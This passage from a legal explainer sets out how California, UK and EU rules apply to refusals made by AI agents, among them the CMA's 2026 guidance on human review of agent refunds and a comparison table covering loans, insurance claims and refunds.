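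In 2026, California extended the idea to employment by banning firing decisions made by AI alone. Laws from the state's 2026 session normally take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date. The ban does not protect customers, but it raises the same problem as Uber's fraud team, because a decision is technically not made by AI alone if a manager signs whatever the software proposes.

Requiring a human to make decisions protects customers only if delay does not replace denial, as it did in Michigan's backlog of fraud investigations. SB 1120 bars software from delaying care, as well as denying it, on grounds of medical necessity, and California insurers also have deadlines for deciding requests. An insurer that had a doctor review every refusal but let cases wait for months would not comply.

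### Who answers for an AI agent's mistake

Consumer law mostly applies in the same way however a firm divides work between people and software. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it in the UK. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, holds a firm responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Firms that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer legislation behind it is.

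The CMA also tells firms to have a human in the loop who is "actively checking that the AI agent is making correct decisions". In the guidance's example of an agent that processes refunds, an experienced person should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers to check that its decisions reflect the type of request and the right time limits and amounts. If the agent overlooks an extended returns policy, the firm should quickly correct its prompts and workflows. Although the quoted wording alone sounds like per-decision review, the example doesn't require an employee to approve each refund, so exception-based operation with regular audits appears to meet the CMA's expectations.

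A firm is still responsible for mistakes that those audits miss. A customer who returns faulty goods has a statutory right to a remedy, and an automatic refusal breaches it just as an employee's refusal would. The CMA's example covers correcting the agent for future customers, but a firm that does only this still owes money to the earlier ones. It has reason to look for them, since it could be ordered to pay compensation and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice.

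UK regulators have repeated this message for personal AI agents, which act for the customer, for example by shopping or dealing with a company. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom, which work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), published a joint statement on these agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as an outline of the regulators' work and of how existing law applies to such agents. According to the statement, as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer rules apply to new technology as to any other product.

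Lewis Silkin also describes a DRCF report on consumers and AI, whose respondents considered it essential to have approval before an agent acts, confirmation before a purchase, spending limits and clear off switches. In one survey it cites, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. The customer usually gives the approval herself, which protects her from an unwanted purchase. Her approval does not affect a lender's decision to refuse her credit, and it would not count as human involvement on the lender's side.

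Several legal questions about AI agents remain open. For example, if a customer's agent receives a refusal and doesn't pass it on, the customer may never learn that she can contest it, even though the firm sent the information the law requires. Writing for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) acknowledges in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that consumer AI agents raise new data protection questions, and promises guidance in spring 2027.

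New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A customer wrongly refused a refund will therefore still depend on contract and consumer law.

### The rules applied to three decisions

The table shows the law as of December 2026, with later dates where they matter. It assumes that under per-decision review the person takes a meaningful part in the decision, and that under exception-based operation nothing about the decision triggered human intervention. The claim is for medical treatment that the insurer considers unnecessary, and the refund is small.

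| Decision | Place | Per-decision review | Exception-based operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | EU | Lawful. Applicants for most consumer loans can still demand human intervention if the assessment involved automated processing. A score that the reviewer follows closely may itself fall under Article 22. | Needs an Article 22 exception, usually the contract, with a right to human intervention and to contest. AI Act oversight duties follow in December 2027. |
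| Loan refusal | UK | Lawful, outside the special rules on automated decisions. | Lawful with information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. |
| Loan refusal | California | Lawful. Federal law requires the lender to give specific reasons. | Lawful, with the same duty to give reasons. The state's automated-decision rules exempt data covered by federal financial privacy law, so they will reach few lenders in 2027. |
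| Claim denial | EU | Lawful, if the reviewer considers the medical file. | Needs explicit consent or a law in the substantial public interest, plus safeguards. |
| Claim denial | UK | Lawful, on the same condition. | Needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law, plus safeguards. |
| Claim denial | California | Required for state-regulated health plans. A qualified clinician must decide. | Unlawful for those plans. They can probably still automate approvals. |
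| Refund refusal | EU | Lawful but not required. | Usually lawful, because a small refund rarely has a significant effect. The customer keeps the same consumer rights. |
| Refund refusal | UK | Lawful but not required. | Usually lawful. The CMA expects regular checks by an experienced person and quick correction of faults. |
| Refund refusal | California | Lawful but not required. | Lawful. Retail refunds are not among the decisions that the state's automated-decision rules cover. |
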